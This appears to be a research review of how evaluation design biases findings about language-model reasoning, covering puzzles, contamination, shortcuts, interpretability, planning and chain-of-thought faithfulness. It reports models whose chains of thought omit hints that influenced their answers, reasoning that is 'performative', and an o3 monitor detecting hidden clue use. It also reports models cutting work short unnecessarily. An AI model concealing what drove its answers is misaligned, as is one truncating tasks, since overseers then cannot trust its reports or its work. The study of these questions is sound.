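Ambiguity is a more serious alternative explanation. A reader might assume that the small kiwis are mentioned because they should be left out. But ambiguity doesn't explain every mistake. Another question is about what Liam should pay now, and it includes both current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. In its answer, o1-preview used last year's prices.

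*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, reports a new test of this part of the study. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, which gave 945 usable questions. On these, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. However, GPT-5.5 judged the added clause to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those 117, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by at most 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

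In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three. That changes the total, so the official answer was wrong and a model that took the clause into account was right. The rerun used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the better results came from the choice of questions rather than from newer models.

The audit is also a filter, and it works in the opposite direction to adversarial filtering. A language model decides which clauses are clear, so it may remove the ones that mislead language models. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and a second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36%. The two often disagreed, but the drop was negligible with either selection. The post also treats it as reasonable to act on a remark about unusually small apricots, and by that standard the kiwi answer would be reasonable too. Not everyone will agree, since small kiwis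 still count toward the total. It would be better to have people judge the clauses before seeing any model's answers.

Recent models seem to do well on school problems when the extra information is plainly irrelevant. It is harder to measure how often they misuse information whose relevance is debatable, because people may not agree on the right answer.

### Puzzles that grow longer

Some members of the same Apple team then used puzzles that a program can generate at any size. The rules of a puzzle stay the same as it grows, so a model that knows the method for a small one also knows the method for a large one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

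In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks sit on one of three pegs in order of size. The player moves them all to another peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps n red and n blue checkers on a line, which takes at least (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

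Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and beyond a certain size all the models scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models fail to develop general reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity.

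#### Small errors in long answers

Measuring difficulty by the number of disks may make the failure look more abrupt than it is. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. A model can therefore appear to collapse even though its method hasn't changed. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, it will solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost none with ten.

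*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this idea by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose labels were in random order, so that a memorised solution would not work. As the number of moves grew, accuracy collapsed in the same way, and a formula based on accumulating small errors fitted the results. The paper presents this as evidence that reasoning had not failed. The fit does mean that the collapse can be explained without a separate breakdown, but it doesn't show what the small errors are, because a badly chosen move spoils an answer just as much as a copying slip does. The experiments in *LEAD* (2026) can distinguish these two kinds of error, because the prompt supplies the best strategy and the model must write down the position after every move.

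Shojaee and colleagues reply that chance is not the main cause. They removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output by making it always choose the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. Unlucky sampling therefore can't be the whole explanation, but accumulating errors remain possible because a model can compute some moves wrongly even without randomness.

The position of the first mistake is also inconclusive. It came at around move 40 with eight disks, around move 100 with ten, and before move 50 with twelve. The researchers were surprised that a model could fail earlier on a larger puzzle. But if the error rate were constant, the position of the first mistake wouldn't depend much on the number of disks and would vary a lot from run to run.

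#### The length limit and the impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the models' collapse on the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, but the models could write at most 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most models collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges after correcting an earlier estimate, so the limit itself can't explain the collapse.

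Lawsen's remaining explanation is that models stop early even when they have room to continue, and he quotes an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". The mistakes at around move 40 in the eight-disk puzzle count against this, because stopping early would shorten the list of moves but not introduce errors.

*Lost in Context* (2026) divides failures on the Tower of Hanoi into those due to a lack of ability and those due to "context anxiety", roughly a model's tendency to cut its work short unnecessarily. Context anxiety accounted for 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which Apple had tested, but only 11% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are rough, because one has to infer from the output why a model failed.

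Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. Still, they could produce the method, and the models Apple tested did no better when the prompt included it. Both results suggest that models have more trouble carrying out hundreds of steps in text than working out what the steps are.

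Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat for k people is enough only if k is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1. Apple used a boat for three, which can carry at most five pairs across, but also tested puzzles with six or more pairs. Every model scores zero on an impossible puzzle, much as it would on a question with a wrong official answer. Shojaee and colleagues now report results only for puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

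#### Familiar puzzles and difficult ones

Among the solvable puzzles, most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31. A constant rate of small errors can't explain this. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

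That may be right, but the Tower of Hanoi also has a simple rule that gives the next move, whereas in River Crossing the player has to choose among several groups of passengers. Shojaee and colleagues answer that an 11-move puzzle leaves few possibilities to search, but even a small search can be harder than following a rule. To separate the effects of familiarity and search, researchers would need an unfamiliar puzzle with a simple rule, or a familiar one that requires search.

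#### Newer models

Newer models get further on some of these puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were the only models that did not collapse on the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level, and every model failed the fifth.

The limit still appears in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), which tested two frontier models on a different task that also requires long chains of steps. At a depth of 255, one model gave 1 correct answer out of 100 and the other gave none. When the models could write and run programs, they got 44 out of 50 right. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded such tools to test the reasoning itself. That is reasonable, but it makes their experiment a test of long calculations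 without aids, which people also find hard. Even *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article favorable to the Apple study, notes that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

The study still shows that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text, even when they were given the method. Its broader suggestion, that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning, needs evidence from tasks whose solutions are hard to find but short to write down.

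### Questions from the training data

Apple's researchers chose puzzles partly because they distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks. They noticed that models scored lower on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. One possible reason is contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data. This is more likely for the 2024 questions, which had been public for longer. The comparison is weak evidence, because different people took the two competitions.

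Contamination can raise a score considerably. If a model would solve 50% of a test without memorised answers but has memorised the answers to 40% of the questions, it scores 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70%, which is the same score as a model that solves 70% of the test without memorised answers.

Previously seen test problems also affect research on training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Some studies of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, reported that its scores rose even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that these results came mostly from Qwen2.5 on well-known benchmarks such as MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and seldom appeared with other model families such as Llama.

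A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so it can't teach a model mathematics. If the score rises anyway, the training must have brought out something the model could already do, such as formatting answers more clearly, working more carefully, or recalling problems it had seen.

Wu and colleagues tested for recall by giving models the beginning of a benchmark question and letting them continue. Qwen2.5 could often complete the MATH-500 questions, but Llama rarely could. An exact continuation is strong evidence that the question was in the training data, because a model that hadn't been trained on it would have almost no chance of guessing the remaining wording and numbers. Failure to continue is weaker evidence that it wasn't, since the model may have learned from a paraphrase. Even a model that can complete a question may work out the answer instead of remembering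 it.

The researchers therefore wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, which they call RandomCalculation. No model can have memorised these problems. Correct rewards improved performance on them, and random rewards did not.

This fits the contamination explanation, but a long sum is a very different task from a competition problem in words. Even in a model that has memorised nothing, random rewards might encourage a way of working that helps with worded problems but not with sums. Competition problems written after Qwen2.5 was trained, and matched to MATH-500 in difficulty, would make a better comparison.

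The claim that random rewards improve reasoning was too broad, because it relied on one convenient family of models and a few old benchmarks. Testing Qwen2.5 on more MATH-500 problems would not have exposed the mistake.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

A model can't recall the answer to a new problem, but the problem may still contain shortcuts. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of 480 easier tasks in the same style, grouped by ideas such as "top and bottom" or "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91% of them in an early test and GPT-4 solved 25%.

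Reasoning models later did much better. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without the ability to run Python. The models received the grids either as text, with a number for each colour, or as images. Each model had to give the new grid and state the rule in words, and people judged whether the rule was correct and captured the intended idea.

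With text, the models' best accuracy was close to human accuracy, but the rules they stated often relied on surface features instead of the intended idea. With images, accuracy was much lower, yet the models often stated a suitable rule but failed to apply it.

Suppose a task's intended rule is to delete the top object, and the top object in every grid also happens to have the lowest colour number. A model that reads the grid as text can delete the object with the lowest number and produce the right grid without checking which object is at the top. A model that sees the image might state the intended rule but misplace one square in its output, and the whole grid then counts as wrong.

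The gap between text and images can be much larger when measured by accuracy than by how often the model finds the intended rule. For example, a model might get 80% of the grids right with text but use an unintended rule in a quarter of those cases, so it finds the intended rule and applies it correctly in 60% of the tasks. With images, it might get only 30% of the grids right, all by the intended rule, but state that rule in another 20% of the tasks, where its grid is wrong. The gap in accuracy is then 50 points, while the gap in finding the intended rule is 10 points (60% for text and 50% for images), assuming that the wrong answers with text all came from wrong rules.

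The comparison with people is also affected by filtering, because the earlier ConceptARC study collected stated rules from human participants only for tasks they solved correctly. The human data therefore leave out cases where someone understood the rule but coloured one square wrongly, whereas the model data include such cases.

Judging the rules a model states also doesn't directly show how it found its answer, because it may state a rule it didn't use, just as a person may explain a guess after the fact. One way to check is to build new grids on which the intended rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers. In the invented task, that only requires giving the top object a higher colour number than the others.

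## How the choice of prompts affects findings about hidden and written reasoning

A model may state a rule that it didn't use, so researchers also look for its reasoning in its activations. They must still choose what text to run through the model, and this choice can change what they find. In an early example, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what individual neurons represent in the last layer of BERT, the language model from the SimpleLogic experiments. For each neuron, they searched a collection of sentences for the ten that activated it most, then looked for something those ten had in common.

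Neuron 221 seemed to represent something different in each collection of text. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated it most included several about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

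Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron or was chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random ones. Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random mixtures of neurons, which nobody would expect to represent a single idea.

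These patterns come from the way BERT arranges sentences. It turns each sentence into 768 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and sentences on similar subjects lie close together. A neuron is one of these coordinates, so its top ten sentences are the points furthest out in one direction. These points are often close together, so the sentences have something in common whatever the direction means. Another collection of sentences occupies a different part of the space, so its furthest points are about something else. Similarly, people in the ten northernmost villages of Italy mostly speak German and those in the ten northernmost villages of Spain mostly speak Galician, but latitude doesn't represent either language.

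Two results support this explanation. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only the numbers BERT produced for it. When the annotators saw a pattern, the top sentences were more likely to be close neighbours in the whole space. Some annotators also found patterns much more often than others, so some of the patterns were probably imagined.

BERT has some directions whose meaning is stable across collections. The team sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show a trend in one collection and almost none would in all four. Testing on a single collection therefore makes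 stable directions look more than ten times as common as they are.

Newer studies usually break a model's activity into features instead of studying neurons. Lindsey and colleagues still label a feature by reading texts that activate it, so the label could be wrong in the same way a neuron's could. They reduce this risk by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

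### Combining two facts without writing anything down

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can combine two facts internally. To complete the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for example, a model could recall that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then who his mother is. The team tested whether the prompt made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall made it use what it knew about him. For some types of relation, they found evidence of both steps in more than 80% of prompts. Averaged over all types, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, and larger models were better at the first step but not the second.

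Counting correct answers is a simple way to measure reasoning, but shortcuts can inflate the result. Consider a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many documents, and a model may answer from that association. It could also ignore her name and guess the United States because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

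A second study by Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove such questions. The team started with about 100,000 candidates. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the team searched 4.8 billion public documents instead and discarded any question whose name and answer appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 questions. They also asked each model the question with the name removed ("In the year the person was born, ...") and excluded the question for that model if it still gave the right answer. Finally, they excluded answers in which the model wrote out the intermediate fact. The Johansson question would fail the first check, and probably the second.

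Models scored about three times as high on a set the team built with the same types of question as their own but without these precautions. The team also examined an earlier set of 8,693 questions about celebrities and found that the name and the answer appeared in the same document for 85% of them. This was true of all 468 questions about the capital of a celebrity's country.

The score is the share of combined questions a model answers correctly, counting only those for which it knows both facts separately. The intermediate fact can be a country, a year, a city or a university, and the results for countries and years were very different from each other.

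| Intermediate fact | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All four types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

GPT-4o's overall score of 7.6% is low mainly because 96% of the questions involve a year. The filter helped create this imbalance. It left few questions of some other types, because their names and answers so often appear in the same document. With equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have averaged about 45% on the two types. Neither figure estimates how often GPT-4o successfully combines facts in ordinary use, because the mix of questions wasn't chosen to match ordinary prompts.

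Yang and colleagues suggest that country questions are easier because facts about countries appear together more often in training data. University names may also help. The team removed universities whose names give away the country, but a name in Polish still hints at Poland. That hint would make the first step easier, but the model would still have to get from Poland to the name of its national anthem. In a smaller model, Mistral 7B, the researchers could recover the intermediate fact from the activations more often for countries than for years, which fits the difference in scores.

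On questions where the intermediate fact was a year, GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its steps. It therefore understood the questions and could combine the facts, but could seldom combine them without writing out the steps.

Stronger evidence that shortcuts aren't necessary comes from OLMo 7B, whose training data are public, so the team could confirm that the name and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. They followed the model through training and found 110 questions for which it knew both facts at some point and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered the combined question correctly for 13 of these, and for 12 of the 13 it had learned the separate facts first. This is good evidence that a small model has the ability but seldom uses it successfully.

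In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Yang's filter would have removed it, because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents. Lindsey and colleagues could keep it because they tested the intermediate step directly, by swapping Texas for another place. When the replacement wasn't a US state, they sometimes had to make the change stronger to alter the answer. The experiment is convincing for this prompt, but the intermediate fact is a place, close to the type Yang's models handled best. A similar question about a birth year might have given a very different impression of the model.

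### Planning the end of a line

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could choose each word as it comes and look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line, or it could look ahead by choosing the final word early and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a second line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

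Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the first word of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the line end in "a powerful habit" instead, and also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Changing the planned word had an effect only at the line break.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in a different model and on more tasks. They counted a model as planning if one of its features met two conditions:

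- The feature promotes a word that the model will write later, not just the next word.
- Suppressing the feature early changes the next word and at least one of the words in between, and the later word disappears from the output.

If the feature affected the output only just before the later word appeared, they called this improvisation.

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, continued the same line about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." This rhymes too, but no feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the end of the line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" seemed to combine with others for compulsion, suggested by "had to". A good rhyme is therefore not evidence that a model planned it.

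Gemma may work differently from Haiku because it is smaller or had different training data. But the two teams also used different tools. Lindsey's team had 30 million features, whereas Nainani's had roughly 400,000 (about 16,000 for each of Gemma's 26 layers). Nainani's team also required the features in its analysis to account for only 60% of the model's prediction, so it could have missed a plan in the remainder.

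The contrast between the two models is also based on very few poems. Finding planning in one couplet shows that a model can plan, but not finding it in one couplet is weak evidence about how often the model plans. If a model planned half of its couplets, a test of one couplet would find no planning half the time. If researchers tested ten couplets and found no planning, they still could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the model plans about a quarter of its couplets.

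#### Different definitions of planning

Later work on rhymes has had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports circuits in other language models similar to those in Haiku. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, which requires that a representation of a later word helps produce both that word and the earlier text that prepares for it. For example, a feature for "accountant" can make a model write "an" rather than "a" before it. Some models met this standard in simple cases. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

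*Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined models from several families, including versions of Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3 with up to 70 billion. Most of them had information at the line break that could support a plan, but they still relied on the last word of the previous line as they wrote. Researchers who had only read the information at the line break would have wrongly concluded that these models use the same mechanism as Haiku.

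These studies agree more than they first appear to. Models often have some information about a rhyme before they need it, but much less often use it to shape the words leading up to it. Planning therefore looks more common when researchers count having this information as planning than when they require the model to use it.

#### Planning in computer programs

Couplets are also an unusual way to estimate how often models plan, because planning is especially useful when a rhyme has to come at a fixed place. Nainani and colleagues therefore tested Gemma on short programming tasks as well. In one, the program has to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before the model began the solution, a feature was already promoting the word "sort", which the model wrote slightly later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a program that never sorted the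 digits and failed the tests.

They analysed the first 60 tasks that instruction-tuned Gemma solved. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the results for the other 36 were unclear. The share of tasks with planning could therefore be anywhere from 22% (13 of 60) to 82% (49 of 60), and this range applies only to tasks the model solved. Reasons for unclear results included that the later word already appeared in the prompt, so the feature might only have been copying it, and that suppressing the feature made the output meaningless. The team also found that the model could switch between planning and improvising from one word to the next, so a single label per task is a simplification.

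The researchers then ran the base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, on the 24 classified tasks. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The tuned version solved all 24 only because the researchers had chosen tasks it could solve, which excluded any task that only the base version could solve. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the tuned version is better overall.

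This selection less easily explains the difference between the two groups of tasks. If the base version's six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have landed in the planned group only about 1.3% of the time. But the tasks that involve planning may be harder.

Two failures are more informative because they suggest that the base version also plans, sometimes towards the wrong target. In one task, it had features for both the correct formula and a wrong one, and it wrote the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong one. As with Leela's forgotten puzzles, a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model didn't look ahead.

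### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

A reasoning model's written working, called its chain of thought, may leave out something that influenced its answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to the question. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude models questions that were too hard for them, along with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. A model that answered correctly had presumably used the hint, but its chain of thought often didn't mention it.

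*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints. Of the 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, the models acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%, which leaves 32.3% in which they acknowledged it in both. A researcher would therefore find an acknowledgment in about a third of cases by reading only the final answers, but in 88% by reading the chains of thought. The results varied widely between models and types of hint.

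Guessing can distort a test of this kind. Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 difficult questions, each with four possible answers and a clue. The model uses the clue on 150 questions and gets them all right. It guesses on the other 850 without using the clue and gets about 212 right. Guesses then make up 59% of the 362 correct answers. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the clue would be accurate for these guesses, but the researchers would count it as an omission.

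Researchers also disagree about whether a real omission makes the written reasoning misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that a hint can affect the answer by changing the written steps, even if those steps never mention it. For instance, a hint towards answer A might make a model write mainly about the evidence for A. The written argument would then help produce the answer, although it would leave out why the model had focused on that evidence. The paper claims only that failing to mention the hint isn't enough to prove a chain of thought inaccurate, not that every chain of thought is accurate.

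#### Clues that require written steps

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suspected that Anthropic's clues were too easy, because a model that can understand a clue without writing anything has no need to write about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published in August 2025, tested this with 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder clues was a software message that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a line of Latin text, so the model had to count the line's 54 characters to get 4,056.

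To prevent lucky guesses, METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and no multiple-choice options. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. A problem that the model could solve 10% of the time would still pass this filter 35% of the time, but the model would rarely answer it correctly without the clue.

METR then measured how often each model could work out a clue without writing any steps. It classified a clue as trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and as requiring written steps if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. The three clues that METR copied from Anthropic were trivial for all the models it tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B).

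METR examined 21,272 responses involving clues that required written steps and found only three that plausibly hid how the model had used the clue. The difficulty of the clues explains part of the apparent contradiction with Anthropic's results, because a model that must write out a calculation to understand a clue will leave the calculation in its chain of thought.

METR also relaxed the definition of an honest chain of thought. Anthropic's definition required the model to acknowledge the clue, while METR's also accepted a chain of thought that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This fails Anthropic's definition because the model makes up a dream instead of acknowledging the clue, but it passes METR's because the calculation is there. Complex clues made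 models show their calculations, but the models still didn't reliably acknowledge where the numbers came from, as Anthropic's definition required.

The near-perfect result is also partly due to how METR chose the clues. It kept only clues that a model could solve at least 95% of the time with written steps, and the result of three in 21,272 covers only those the model could hardly ever solve without writing steps. When the model solves one of these clues, it has therefore almost certainly written something useful. The result is still important because it shows that people and other models could understand what the model wrote, which METR notes was not guaranteed.

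Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the responses that did use a clue would have been a small and possibly unusual sample. METR therefore wrote a prompt that made the models use the clues reliably, but it acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to detect whether a clue had been used. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and correctly cleared 96.2% of the responses that had no clue. Even for trivial clues, it detected 99% of cases on average. Presumably the correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when nothing in the chain of thought leads up to it.

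However, the two groups of responses involved different problems. METR took the responses with clues from problems that the model couldn't solve, and the responses without clues from problems that it had solved at least once in ten attempts. A detector that measured only the difficulty of the problem would therefore do better than chance. Using the same problems for both groups would be hard, because if the model can solve a problem on its own, a correct answer doesn't show that it used the clue.

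### Easy and hard questions without hints

Hints are artificial, but the difficulty of a question seems to matter in much the same way without them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux is a checked version of the MMLU test, and its questions mostly require recall. GPQA-Diamond contains much harder science questions that often take several steps. The researchers tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict their final answers at many points in the chain of thought, using three methods:

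- A probe predicted the final answer from the model's activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut off the chain of thought and made the model answer immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were often correct from the start, long before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. Boppana and colleagues call this writing "performative" because the model continues as if it were still working out the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together as the model wrote.

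They compared how quickly the probe's predictions from the activations and Gemini's predictions from the text improved over the chain of thought. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and Gemini's rises from 20% to 95%, the rates are 0.15 and 0.75, a difference of 0.60. A difference near zero means that the answer became clearer in the text and in the activations at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS averaged 0.435 and 0.227, so the benchmarks differed less for this model, and its writing lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

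The researchers had trained the probe on MMLU questions, which might explain why it did worse at first on GPQA-Diamond. But the forced answers required no training and gave a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, with 0.505 on the easier set and 0.010 on the harder one. The comparison still can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter, because the two sets differ in both.

Even when a probe can predict the answer early, the rest of the written reasoning may still be useful. On one question about Python programming, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured an answer that would be correct in Python 2. At step 38, it considered how Python 3 differs and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Written reasoning can therefore serve as a check, though it will seldom change the answer to an easy question.

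To estimate how much the extra writing contributed, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident. On MMLU-Redux, this removed 68% of the text and kept 97% of the original accuracy. It removed less of the text on GPQA-Diamond.

Signs of a change of mind, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, also seem to be meaningful. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These responses had about 0.020 such signs per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. However, the researchers couldn't establish a consistent order, as the text sometimes changed after the probe's prediction did and sometimes before.

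Difficulty also depends on the model. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. For that model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain of thought. On the same questions, then, the written reasoning was largely performative in the biggest model but apparently necessary in the smallest. Questions that one model can't answer without written steps may not require them from a stronger model, so researchers need to measure how well each new model does without written steps.

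## Designing a test that can tell search from heuristics

A researcher can rule out a shortcut fairly easily by removing or reversing the suspected cue. Distinguishing a network that searches from one that recognises multi-move patterns is much harder, because both represent and use future steps. The table shows what to expect from pure cases on six tests, but a real network is probably a mixture.

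| Test | If the network searches | If it recognises multi-move patterns | If it uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the solution deeper | Accuracy falls as lines get longer or branch more | Accuracy depends on how common the pattern was in training | Accuracy stays level while the cue still works |
| Compare the move with the evaluation | Right moves come with high evaluations | Right moves come with high evaluations | Right moves often come with low evaluations |
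| Change the represented future step | The choice changes to suit the new step | The choice changes if the pattern needs that step | The choice stays the same |
| Improve or spoil an alternative line | The choice follows the better outcome, even in unfamiliar lines | The choice follows the better outcome in familiar lines | The choice changes only if the cue changes |
| Change a rule | The network learns the rule from single moves and applies it in longer lines | The network needs examples of the longer lines | Accuracy depends on whether the cue still works |
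| Reverse the surface cue | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls below chance |

Three tests can expose a shortcut: comparing the move with the evaluation, changing a future step, and reversing the cue. But they would not usually distinguish search from multi-move patterns. Reversing the cue is the most convincing, because in positions where a sacrifice with check looks natural but loses, a network that simply favors sacrifices will do worse than one that moves at random. The evaluation test should compare positions in which the network is equally confident of its move.

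Replacing a future step is more informative than deleting it. In the knight puzzle, researchers could try to make Leela represent the rook's future square as h3 instead of h4, then check whether it switches to a first move that suits h3. But a network with a learned pattern for h3 would also pass this test.

Varying the depth of test items can separate search from learned patterns only if researchers control how familiar the items are. Long patterns are probably rarer in training than short ones, so accuracy could fall with depth whether a model searches or relies on patterns. A generated task avoids this problem if its training data contain every depth equally often. In chess, researchers could compare puzzles of the same length that differ in how many plausible replies the opponent has.

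In tests with alternative lines, researchers should record each move's raw score before the network converts the scores to probabilities, since one probability can rise merely because another falls. If spoiling line B changes the raw score of line A's first move, the network is probably comparing the lines internally. If the score doesn't change, the network might still be searching, because the conversion to probabilities compares all the moves anyway.

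Changing a rule of chess seems the most promising way to separate search from pattern recognition. *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* points out that a network that looked ahead could find the bishop's defence in the knight puzzle variation with a bishop on d2, even if it had not seen that defence in training. Nobody can be sure what Leela has seen, but a new rule would let researchers test it on patterns they know were not in its training data.

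Suppose researchers let bishops also move one square straight backwards. They train the network on this rule using only positions in which the new move matters immediately, then test it on positions in which the move would block a checkmate two moves later. Success would be hard to explain with stored multi-move patterns, because the training data contained none that used the new move. Failure would be weaker evidence against search, since a network might compute present and future moves in separate parts and learn the rule only for present ones. As with help mates, learning speed alone wouldn't show whether the network searches.

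Researchers can also vary how much the test positions differ from the training examples, so the result need not be a yes or no.

### Stating the claim and the population

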